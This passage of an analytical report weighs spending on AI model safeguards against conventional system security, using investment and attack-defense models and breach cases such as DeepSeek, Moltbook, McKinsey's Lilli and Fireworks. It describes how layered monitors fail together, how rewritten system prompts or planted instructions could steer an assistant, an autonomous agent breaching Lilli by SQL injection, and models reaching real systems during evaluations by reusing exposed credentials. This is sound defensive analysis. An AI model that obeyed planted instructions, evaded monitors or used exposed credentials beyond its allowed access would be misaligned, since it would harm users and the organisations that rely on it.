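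Many protections can only be bought whole, which smooth curves also fail to show. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, gives each protection a price and a factor by which it multiplies the risk, and looks for the best set a budget will buy. Suppose one measure costs $3,000 and lets 30% of attacks through, while two others each cost $2,000 and let 50% through. The first is the best value per dollar, but an owner with $4,000 should buy the other two, which together let 25% through.

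### How much to spend in total

The equal-returns rule divides a budget but doesn't set its size. To set the size, the owner increases spending on protection until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, analyzed this decision for a company protecting one set of information, such as a customer list.

In their notation, L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that an attack comes at all, and v is the chance that the attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. The expected loss is therefore vL. Spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and the company chooses z to maximize

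[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

At the best z, L times the slope of S equals −1, which is the dollar-for-dollar condition in symbols. Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and that enough money brings that chance as close to zero as the company likes.

They then try two families of curves. The simplest member of the first is S = v/(αz + 1). With L = $400,000, v = 1 and α = 0.00001, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach and cuts the expected loss by $200,000. A second $100,000 would cut it by only about $67,000. The best amount to spend is $100,000, or 25% of the initial expected loss. In both families, the best amount never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the initial expected loss, and it is often much less.

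For the second family, S = v^(αz+1), with the same L and α, the company should spend nothing when v is below about 0.1, because the information is already fairly safe, or when v is above about 0.7, because an improvement costs too much. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell a business unit, where so many people could leak the plan that monitoring them all isn't worth the money. A company may therefore be right to leave its worst weakness alone, so allocating a security budget by ranking vulnerabilities can waste money.

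Lelarge proved that the 37% cap holds for a much wider class of curves, those on which each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending, z. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains, and every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. The original expected loss was therefore at least R·e^(z/R), so z is at most a fraction (z/R)·e^(−z/R) of it. That fraction is largest when z = R, where it equals 1/e, or about 37%. A company at the cap spends 37% of its original expected loss, still expects to lose another 37%, and is better off by the remaining 26%.

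The cap provides a check on the earlier example. At the best split of two units, further effort lowers the summed risk by about 0.08 per unit, so two units is the right total if a breach causes a loss of about 12 units. Without protection, the expected loss would be about 7.4 units, and the two-unit budget is 27% of that.

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found curves that break the cap, for threats that a company can remove completely at a finite price. Suppose the expected loss is $100,000, a complete fix costs $100,000, and the fraction of the risk that remains is the square of the fraction of the fix still undone. The best spending is then $50,000, which leaves an expected loss of $25,000. Willemson showed that under curves satisfying all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, the best spending can come arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss,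 and that it can approach 100% if one technical condition on smoothness is relaxed.

This exception matters for the surrounding system because many conventional flaws have a complete fix. If a database is open to the public, an access rule may do nothing until it is finished, and then it may end the problem. A shop that expects to lose $100,000 through such a database should pay $60,000 to rebuild it if no cheaper fix exists. Gordon and Loeb exclude such cases by assuming that new security work has no fixed costs. The cap is better suited to gradual improvements, such as another month of tuning a classifier.

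They also assume a single threat that does not respond to the defense, a company that cares only about average losses, and losses well short of catastrophe. The 37% figure therefore should not limit spending to stop a model from helping someone with a pathogen. When the attacker does respond to the defense, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the best level of spending can be as high as the whole potential loss.

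Gordon and Loeb, with their colleague Lei Zhou, still recommend 37% as a general ceiling in work on AI-driven attacks, described in *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (University of Maryland Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026). The ceiling is a reasonable first check on a large budget request, but a company that rejected every request above it would turn down some very good repairs.

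### The "weakest-link fallacy"

The arithmetic for alternative routes supports the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. Hoepman, in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, objects that a properly designed secure system is not built as a chain. A plane can land after losing an engine, and a bridge survives a broken screw. A burglar who forces the lock still has to deal with the alarm, and an intruder who gets through a company's firewall still faces network monitoring and antivirus software. Hoepman also counts measures that work after an attack. The operator of a smart-card payment system can spot cloned cards in its records and blacklist them, leaving the thief little time to spend the money.

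Hoepman is right about layers, which people who quote the saying tend to forget. But the weakest lock still matters in Hoepman's account, because the house is as weak as that lock combined with the alarm. The alarm is valuable because it covers every door.

The furniture shop can buy protection of that kind too. If the alternative routes have breach chances of 0.1 and 0.5, and an alert on large downloads of customer records stops half of the thefts on either route, the table is safe with a probability of 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71. Halving the system's risk alone gives 0.675. Deleting old records also helps on both routes because it leaves less to steal. An owner who asks only whether to spend on the model or the servers can easily miss such measures.

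### When layers fail together

Multiplying the layers' breach probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail in the same conditions, they all fail one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes.

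For any two layers, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances plus a covariance, which is positive when the same attacks tend to beat both. This can happen even if the layers don't influence each other. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same attack 1% of the time. But if one attack in ten is hard, and each filter misses 82% of the hard attacks and 2% of the others, each still misses 10% overall, while 6.8% of attacks get past both.

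*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this formula to AI models that write, check and attack software. Models trained on overlapping public data may fail on the same problems, and buying a second model from another vendor doesn't remove the overlap. Ghanem treats the claim that models in all three roles fail together as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured it across all three.

There is good evidence that programs written by AI agents tend to fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program, and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written versions and a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared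 with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Redundancy still helped. A single version failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed. However, the test inputs were random, and an attacker would search for inputs that make several versions fail together.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured something closer to the shop's problem of stopping an agent's harmful actions before they run. The layers were several language models acting as judges and a set of fixed rules that match patterns in the proposed action. Of 560 actions that the layers should have blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, and both actually missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would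 both have missed 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%.

Here, the fixed rules count as system security and the judges as model-level safeguards. Yang's result suggests that a company with one kind of layer on a route should usually add the other kind next. A layer's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it will add to the other layers. When Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell by a fifth, but the extra rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

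It is unclear how far this carries over. The rules missed 53% of cases outside the area they usually cover. On a separate set, every layer missed most of the cases, and the rules' failures overlapped much more with the judges'. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the layers, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

Overlap also changes which layer to improve. In the earlier example, the layers had breach chances of 0.1 and 0.5. If every attack that beats the stronger layer also beats the weaker one, the joint breach chance is 0.1 instead of 0.05. Halving the stronger layer's breach chance then lowers the joint chance to 0.05, while halving the weaker layer's may change nothing. This is the best-shot case, and an owner who assumed independence and paid for whichever halving was cheaper could end up with the same joint breach chance as before.

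Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) that claims that layers fail independently are rarely correct, and that independence isn't the best possible result anyway. Two layers that each fail often can still stop every attack if they never fail on the same one. Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing each layer to stop the attacks most likely to get past the others. For refund fraud, that favors adding a hard spending limit over adding a second classifier, because clever wording can fool both classifiers but doesn't affect the limit.

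Layers can fail together even without a difficult attack. If one administrator's account can switch off both the classifier and the permission layer, a thief who steals its password can bypass both. The account is therefore an alternative route around the layers. If an attacker gets through the layers with probability 0.05, and a thief gets the account with probability 0.05, the total probability of a breach is 0.0975. Adding a third layer that stops half of the attacks on the main route, but that the same account can also switch off, reduces this to 0.074. Securing the account instead reduces it to 0.05.

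## Attackers who choose their target and respond

Attackers who can compare the routes into the furniture shop will take the best one, instead of arriving on every route at a fixed rate.

In the earlier example of two alternative routes to the customer table, an attempt has a 0.1 chance of success through the model and a 0.5 chance through the old test server. A thief with time for only one attempt will choose the server. Halving the model's breach chance, which helped a little when both routes were under steady attack, now gains the shop nothing. Securing the server helps until its breach chance drops below 0.1. The thief then switches to the model, and the shop has to secure both routes together to reduce the risk further.

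The thief's costs matter too. Suppose the table is worth $5,000 to the thief, and stealing it costs $500 through the server or $3,000 through the assistant. If the shop raises the cost of the server route to $4,000, the thief goes through the assistant and still makes $2,000. The theft stops only when both routes cost more than $5,000, so partial repairs may prevent very little.

### When an attack is worth making

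Varian ends the paper on system reliability by briefly modeling an adversary. The attacker's effort, y, cancels the defender's effort, x, unit for unit, so the system works with probability P(x − y). The defender gains v if the system works and pays c per unit of effort. The attacker gains w if the system fails and pays d per unit.

The outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, c/v or d/w. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to keep the attacker from returning. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the maximum effort, and the attacker keeps attacking.

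The shop's earlier numbers show why. Its ratio is 2/10, or 0.2, so the shop stops at 1.61 units of effort when nobody is attacking. At that point, further effort would raise reliability at a rate of only 0.2 per unit, and an attacker's first bit of effort would lower it at the same rate. If a failure is worth 4 to the attacker, that first bit of effort gains 0.8 per unit. The effort is worthwhile at a cost of 0.4 per unit (a ratio of 0.1), but not at a cost of 2 per unit (a ratio of 0.5).

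The rule is too optimistic because this comparison covers only the first bit of effort, and an all-out attack can be profitable even when a small one isn't. Protection has diminishing returns, so each unit an attacker removes gains them more than the one before. At a cost of 1.5 per unit, the attacker's ratio is 0.375, which is still worse than the shop's. But canceling all 1.61 units would cost 2.41 and make failure certain, for a profit of 1.59, compared with 0.80 from doing nothing and hoping the system fails by itself.

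The defender can also change the benefit in the attacker's ratio. Deleting old customer records, for example, makes an attack less worthwhile.

### One attack against many components

A defender with several components to protect has a further problem, because the attacker needs only one of them. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey of contests over several targets, give the result for a defender with budget X who must hold n components against an attacker with budget Y. Whoever spends more on a component wins it. In equilibrium, the defender holds all of them with probability

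- 1 − nY/(2X), if X is at least nY
- X/(2nY), if X is smaller.

With X = 10 and Y = 1, the defender has ten times the attacker's budget, but that advantage runs out quickly.

| Components | Defender's average spending on each | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both sides have to be unpredictable. If the attacker knew that the defender had spent exactly 5 units on each of two components, it could breach either one by spending slightly more than 5. So the defender draws a random number between 0 and 10 and spends that amount on each component. The budgets limit only average spending, so the attacker can save up by not attacking 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it picks one component at random and spends a random amount between 0 and 10 on it. It outspends the defender in half of these attacks, so the chance of a breach is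 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. With ten components, the defender can spend an average of only 1 on each. The attacker can then match that average while attacking every time, and it wins half the time.

Suppose the shop connects its assistant to a delivery firm, a review site and a marketing tool, and gives each of them credentials that open the whole customer table. Each integration adds a component to defend. With these budgets, each one lowers the chance of holding every component by five percentage points, so the chance is down to a half with ten components. To stay at 0.90, the shop would have to add 5 units to its budget for every integration, which is five times the attacker's entire budget. Few integrations bring that much extra money for security. Dropping one is often cheaper: with ten components, removing one does as much good as increasing the budget by 11%. Giving the delivery firm access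 only to addresses would also remove a component.

Under the formula, the defender's best plan is to spend the same amount on every component, so if the model is one of ten ways to reach the table, it should get a tenth of the money. This holds only if a dollar buys equal protection everywhere and every component exposes the same data, which is rarely true. Still, starting with an even split between the model and everything else fails to account for the number of other components.

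Another strong assumption is that the higher spender always wins. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) derives the single random attack under this rule and contrasts it with earlier work in which luck also affects each contest, where theory predicts that the attacker will attack every component. The paper also reports an experiment with both rules. Attackers picked a single random target more than 80% of the time without luck and almost 45% of the time with it. With luck, they attacked every target less than 30% of the time. People seem to concentrate their attacks more than the theory predicts, but an automated attacker that can try another target for a few cents has less reason to do so.

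Kovenock and Roberson also consider groups of redundant targets. An attacker who goes after such a group has to beat every target in it, and so must put resources into each. Adding a layer to an existing route forces the attacker to spread its resources in this way, whereas a new integration gives it another place to concentrate them.

### Waiting to see where attackers strike

In the contest every component is equally exposed, but in a real shop some are much weaker than others, and the owner often doesn't know which. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2009) models a defender in this position over many rounds. In each round the attacker hits the component that is cheapest to attack, if the attack is profitable. The defender sees which component was hit and can fix it before the next round. The less the defender knows about which components are weakest, the less it gains from protecting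 them in advance, because much of the money would go to components nobody was going to attack.

For example, suppose the shop has ten components, and each costs $5,000 to fix. Two are weak enough to be worth attacking, but the owner can't tell which two. Fixing all ten costs $50,000. If the owner instead waits for the two attacks, at say $8,000 each, and then fixes those two components, the total is $26,000. So the owner should wait, even though effective fixes are available from the start. A reliable security test that identified the two weak components would let the owner fix them first for only $10,000, so the test is worth up to $16,000 to this shop.

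Böhme and Moore find that the case for waiting depends on how much of its earlier spending a company recovers when it upgrades later. Sunk costs can make waiting the worse choice. If the shop has built its whole website around one unsafe login system, fixing it later means throwing away work it has already paid for. If each late fix cost $20,000 instead of $5,000, waiting would cost $56,000 in total, and fixing everything first would be cheaper.

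The case for waiting also fails when the harm is irreversible. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once a single attack costs more than $20,000. Leaked medical conversations can't be made private again, and an AI developer can't learn from the theft of its weights and do better next time, because the thief already has them. Waiting also requires the defender to notice the attack, so it doesn't help against a thief who copies a database undetected.

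These conditions don't match the division between model safeguards and system security. If customers get the sofa assistant to do their homework, the shop can wait for complaints and then adjust a classifier. It shouldn't wait for a complaint before checking whether strangers can read its order records. A developer whose model could help somebody make a pathogen also shouldn't wait for the first successful jailbreak before acting.

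### More capable AI and the need for defense

The number of components and the damage from a breach also depend on how a company uses AI. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) models a company that chooses how widely to deploy an AI system (α) and how much to spend on defending it (d). The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), and the damage is λαθ, where θ is the system's capability and λ reflects how damaging breaches are for that company.

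Companies get the most out of capable AI by giving it more data, connections and authority to act. Choi's central assumption is that they do this before their controls have caught up. Choi therefore includes capability in the damage, although a capable system with no access to anything would add none.

If λθ is above 1, the best amount to spend is

d = α(√(λθ) − 1).

If λ is 2, the company should spend one unit on defense per unit of deployment at a capability of 2, and two units at a capability of 4.5. The extra spending lowers the chance of a breach from 0.50 to 0.33, but each breach does so much more damage that defense spending plus expected losses rises from 3 to 5 per unit of deployment.

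As AI improves, the burden can grow faster than the benefit, and the company then uses less AI. In Choi's illustration for health care, where λ is 2, raising capability from 1 to 2 cuts deployment from 1.17 to 1.00 and roughly doubles total defense spending, from 0.49 to 1.00. Above a capability of 2, the productivity gains outweigh the burden and deployment grows again. In the retail illustration, where λ is 0.71, deployment never falls. Choi scaled λ from average breach costs in each industry, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect and are not predictions for any particular hospital.

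The result no longer holds if a company can upgrade its AI without widening the system's authority, or if it limits the damage enough to bring λ below 1. Both require work on the surrounding system, which means narrowing permissions, separating data and limiting how far a breach can spread. Some evidence suggests that many companies haven't done this work. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. As Choi acknowledges, though, the survey doesn't show that more capable agents get more authority, which the argument requires.

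Choi's formula also has no term for the robustness of the AI model itself. If a newer model resists prompt injection better than the old one, each unit of deployment may be less exposed, and the company may need less additional defense than the formula gives. The analysis is good evidence that the defense budget should grow with an AI system's authority, but weaker evidence about how to divide that budget, because Choi did not include robustness training as a spending option.

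### Discovery and repair against an attacker who moves second

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other reacts. The defender first invests in finding flaws, at a rate m, and in repairing the system after a break-in, at a rate μ. The attacker sees both rates and decides how hard to search. If the attacker finds the flaw before the defender does, it profits for as long as the break-in lasts, which is 1/μ on average.

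The attacker gains v per unit of time inside the system, each unit of search effort finds flaws at a rate r, and each unit costs c. The attacker stays away if

m × μ ≥ vr/c.

Because the two rates are multiplied, fast repair can make up for slow discovery, and vice versa. In the paper's main example, both rates start at 1 and vr/c is 4, which gives the attacker a 0.50 chance of breaking in. Doubling either rate alone lowers that chance to 0.29, and doubling both deters the attacker completely. Doubling the repair rate also halves the time the attacker spends inside.

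Deterrence isn't always worth its price. With the repair rate fixed at 1 and a loss to the defender of 8 per unit of time, Majumdar and Chavan's results give three cases:

- If a unit of discovery costs 2 or more, the defender should buy none and live with the risk.
- If it costs between 1 and 2, the defender should buy some, and attacks continue.
- If it costs 1 or less, the defender should buy just enough to deter the attacker.

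When the defender can buy both capabilities, the cheapest way to deter attackers is usually to invest the same total amount in each, including what it has already invested. Deterrence is worth buying if either capability is cheap enough.

The most relevant experiment varies what each unit of search effort costs the attacker. At 4 or more, the defender's existing capabilities are enough and it buys nothing. At 0.6, the defender pays for full deterrence. At 0.25, deterrence is too expensive, so the defender buys a lot of repair and a little discovery. At 0.125, the lowest cost tried, it buys only faster repair. Attackers then break in about 73% of the time, but they spend less time inside than if the defender could pay only for discovery. The expected time inside is 0.30 instead of 0.79, and the defender's total cost is 4.10 instead of 6.57.

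When attacks are very cheap, defenders should therefore move money from preventing break-ins to ending them, provided that the damage grows with time. A stolen API key fits this condition because it costs its owner more every hour until somebody cancels it. But nearly all the harm from a stolen customer table or stolen weights is done once the copy is complete, so repair is worth little and the defender has to prevent the theft. Majumdar and Chavan state that the parameters are invented, so 0.125 doesn't correspond to any real price.

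The paper also considers whether the defender ever finishes finding and blocking attacks, which is more relevant to the choice between model and system. If the list of possible attacks is finite, testing always has some chance of finding each one that remains, and repairs last, then the defender eventually blocks them all. If the list keeps growing, for instance because longer conversations allow new jailbreaks, the defender can eventually block any particular attack and still have others open at every moment.

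An organization can list its keys, databases and logins and work through them, although new software keeps adding to the list, but nobody can list every wording that might fool a model. Work on the model is therefore much more valuable when a repair generalizes. If there are 100 attacks and testers find one at random each round, with repeats, fixing them all individually takes an average of 519 rounds. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair covers a whole family, the average is 29. Robustness training that only teaches a model to refuse the exact prompts in a test set is slow in the same way as fixing attacks individually.

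### What AI has done to the cost of attack

There is now evidence that attacks have become cheaper. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, compared with September. Attackers were using agent software built for legitimate security testing, and running it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. This software was faster than people working without it, searched exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that security companies are also tracking the rise.

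The NCSC found nothing new in these weaknesses and judged that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But an attacker could now find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. An earlier NCSC assessment had forecast that by 2027, AI would help attackers exploit known flaws and increase the number of attacks on systems that lacked the latest security fixes.

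This evidence is limited because it is a judgment based on incidents and includes no estimate of what an attack costs. The rise is also recent. As late as November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software companies were discovering.

Defenders' costs have fallen too, and Varian's comparison depends on the two sides' relative costs. The same article reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But a patch protects a shop only after somebody installs it, and David Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Attackers seem to have gained more, at least for now.

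In the contest formula, halving the cost of an attack doubles what the attacker's budget buys, which is as bad for the defender as doubling the number of components. If a shop had a 0.50 chance of holding all ten of its components, that chance would drop to 0.25. The shop could recover by doubling its own budget or halving the number of components. On December 1, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, the NCSC advised companies to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Exposing less reduces n, the number of components, and patching faster raises the repair rate.

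Cheaper attacks also weaken the case for waiting. If lower costs make four of the ten components in the example worth attacking, instead of two, waiting costs $52,000 and fixing everything first costs $50,000. The case for waiting also depended on attackers hitting one component at a time, and software that tries every component may hit all four in one night.

For most companies that use AI, this evidence favors putting effort into securing the surrounding system. Attackers are finding conventional flaws with known fixes, many of which end the problem completely. The summer's accidents with AI models support the same conclusion. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin's September article. Monitoring is also worthwhile because the new attack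 software is noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

The argument is weaker for a leading AI developer. The NCSC's findings cover organizations in general, and a developer that has already closed the easy routes into its systems has less to gain from closing more. AI also makes models easier to attack, since one model can continuously write jailbreaks and test them against another. If the worst harm a developer could cause is giving a user dangerous help, easier jailbreaking makes work on its model safeguards more worthwhile, for the same reason that easier scanning makes it more worthwhile for the shop to secure its servers. Those safeguards may also make everyone else harder to attack by preventing the model from helping attackers, but only to the extent that attackers can't switch to another company's model.

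## Conventional flaws in AI products: cases and counts

The NCSC's findings cover organizations of every kind. For AI products, the public evidence is some well-documented breaches and a few attempts to count flaws. Interpreting this evidence requires a way to tell a conventional flaw from a weakness in the model.

### A test for conventional flaws

A flaw is conventional if it would remain after the model was replaced with ordinary, competently written code that does the same job, such as a menu of stock answers. If the furniture shop's ticket vendor left its database open to the public, that flaw would be conventional, because a stranger could read the tickets just as easily if the customers had been clicking through a menu.

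A harder case is an assistant that looks up orders by writing its own database queries, which the shop's server runs without checking them. Suppose a customer persuades the model to write a query that fetches everyone's orders. The attack works partly because the model can be persuaded, whereas each button on a menu would run one fixed query. It also works because the server's database account could read every customer's orders, when it needed only those of the customer who had logged in. That access would be a mistake even if the shop used a menu instead, because any bug in the menu could expose the same records.

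This case combines a persuadable model with an overly broad permission, and only the permission is a conventional flaw. The test therefore works better on individual weaknesses than on whole incidents.

For a whole incident, it is more useful to consider whether a perfectly robust model would have changed the outcome. No jailbreak would work on such a model, and it would never follow instructions hidden in the material it reads. It could change the outcome even when the original flaw is conventional. For example, it would ignore instructions that an intruder had planted in the shop's unprotected help pages.

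### Databases open to anyone

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined the internet-facing systems of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) reported that within minutes they found a database that anyone could open, and take full control of, without a password. It contained chat histories, secret keys and operational details. BeyondMachines' *Researchers discover DeepSeek servers exposed unprotected leaking sensitive records* describes more than a million log entries, starting on January 6. The entries covered about three weeks when Wiz published its findings on January 29, but their dates don't show when the database became public. Wiz warned DeepSeek, which closed the database.

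A perfectly robust model would have made no difference, since nobody has to send the model a message to open a database.

Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes users' messages to models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its owner, the Turkish company Codeway, kept the messages in Firebase, a Google service for storing app data, and mistakenly set the access rules to public. According to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, anyone could read or delete about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. An independent researcher reported the problem to Codeway on January 20, 2026, and the company fixed it in all its apps within hours. The data may have been exposed for a long time before that, and it is hard to know whether anyone copied it.

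The app's models came from companies that invest heavily in model safeguards, but those safeguards did not protect the copies of the conversations that Codeway had stored.

AI did make the leak worse, because the messages included requests for help with suicide, which people might confide to a chatbot but would hardly enter in a menu. If a menu had replaced the model, the flaw would still have existed, but the leak would have done less harm. James Wickett, who runs a software security company, told Hackread that the mistake was ordinary but that the private nature of the messages made it much more dangerous.

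Sears Home Services, a repair business, made a similar mistake with customer-service assistants like the furniture shop's. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes three databases without passwords that held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings. Some recordings continued after the customer's call ended.

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and chat, went viral in early 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had an AI write the site, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. The site used the database service Supabase and included a Supabase key in its web pages, where any visitor could find it. Neowin explains that such a key is normally safe to publish if the site's owner also sets up row-level security, rules about which records each visitor may see or change. Moltbook had no such rules,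 so the public key opened the entire database. Anyone on the internet, logged in or not, could read and change the site's core data, according to Fortune (2026).

Wiz discovered this flaw too. Its *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the flaw exposed 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and 1.5 million tokens that agents used to identify themselves. Moltbook fixed it within hours with Wiz's help, according to Particle.news' *Supabase Error Exposed Moltbook’s Database*.

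More robust agents would not have kept the email addresses private, but they could have prevented some other harm. Outsiders could edit posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions in them for other people's agents, and a robust agent would have ignored those instructions. Okta's *Agents run amok* warns that an outsider could also use an agent's key to post in its name, for example to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency. Robustness doesn't help there because the real agent isn't involved.

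A model better at writing code could also have prevented the episode by setting up row-level security when it wrote the site. Training the model to refuse harmful requests or resist manipulation would not have helped.

### Lilli and the writable prompts

An intruder who can write to an AI product's database may be able to change how the product behaves. The clearest example is Lilli, an AI assistant that tens of thousands of McKinsey consultants use for research and client work.

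On February 28, 2026, an AI agent built by the security company CodeWall attacked McKinsey's Lilli without a password or human help. According to Wharton, the agent found 22 API endpoints (addresses where programs send requests) that required no login. It then used SQL injection, which makes a server run part of the attacker's text as a database command. In under two hours, it could read and change the whole production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 confidential files and 57,000 user accounts. McKinsey responded quickly and reported no evidence that anyone had accessed client data beyond CodeWall's test.

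The missing logins and the SQL injection are both conventional flaws, and a perfectly robust model would have kept none of those messages private.

The database also held 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that determine how Lilli interprets questions, assesses risks and gives advice. The agent had permission to rewrite them. An attacker could therefore have changed the advice given to consultants across the firm without changing Lilli's code, and the consultants would have had no obvious reason to distrust it.

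How much a perfectly robust model would have helped depends on the new instructions. It would probably still have refused to explain how to make a poison because of its safety training. But the attacker might instead have instructed Lilli to favor a certain supplier or to leave currency risk out of its analyses. A company may legitimately give its assistant instructions like these, and the model can't tell who wrote them. Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority over users' messages, so that users can't override the model's rules. A model that has learned this well would follow the attacker's instructions more reliably.

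The same database contained 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli uses. An attacker who altered a sales figure in one passage could mislead the model without giving it any instruction that it might refuse.

A database flaw like this is a route around the model's protections, much like the administrator's account that could switch off two layers at once. It also lowers the return on further work on the model. Suppose the furniture shop's system prompt, with its rules on refunds and privacy, prevents $100,000 of losses a year, and another month of work on it would prevent a further $10,000. If an intruder rewrites the prompt at the start of the year with probability q, the month's work is worth only

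(1 − q) × $10,000.

If q is 0.02, the work is still worth $9,800, and the state of the database hardly affects the decision. If q is 0.9, the work is worth only $1,000, and securing the database would restore most of the value of the shop's existing rules. A company with a badly exposed database should therefore secure its prompts before refining them. For Lilli, q must have been high for any competent attacker who tried, given how quickly CodeWall's agent got in.

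A company can repair this inexpensively by keeping its prompts where the assistant can read but not change them, and by comparing each prompt with an approved copy before using it. Wharton recommends such integrity checks, along with version histories, access controls and a record of every change.

CodeWall demonstrated that it could change the prompts, which shows that harm was possible but not that anyone suffered it. The company also has a commercial interest in a dramatic result.

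### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI suffered a theft. The company runs openly available models on its own servers for thousands of businesses. One was Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents. Notion had Fireworks run a model that sorted chats into categories for a feature called Insights, which showed customers how their staff were using AI.

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had used them to read settings in which some customers had stored API keys and other secrets (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets or models.

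The second breach, by a different route, began on October 23, when attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. The next day they reached the machines and ran a program that exposed more customer data. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the thieves obtained billing records, secrets and datasets in the two breaches.

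Fireworks detected the October 24 intrusion the same day, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). The company replaced credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and isolated the affected machines. It reported no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25.

Fireworks first warned Notion on November 2, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), but only about artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks on November 4. It did not learn until November 6 that the attackers might also have customers' data, which turned out to include chat transcripts from Insights. The leak affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, but they could still expose a password or a client's name that someone had pasted into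 a chat.

Fireworks should not have had the transcripts. According to a Notion help page cited in KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some. Fireworks AI's documentation describes a zero-retention policy with one exception, a service that stores conversations for 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. It is unclear whether this exception explains the stored chats, since Fireworks's November update does not discuss Notion. Either way, Notion was relying on a promise it had not verified. Sending a marked test message and asking Fireworks to search for it a day later might have revealed the problem.

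Even if the model that sorted the chats had been perfectly robust, none of this would have changed. The credentials would have given the intruder the same kind of access at a company that hosted ordinary websites. This conclusion is provisional because Fireworks has not disclosed how the intruder first obtained the credentials. If an employee's AI agent leaked them after reading hidden instructions, a more robust model might have prevented the October 6 breach.

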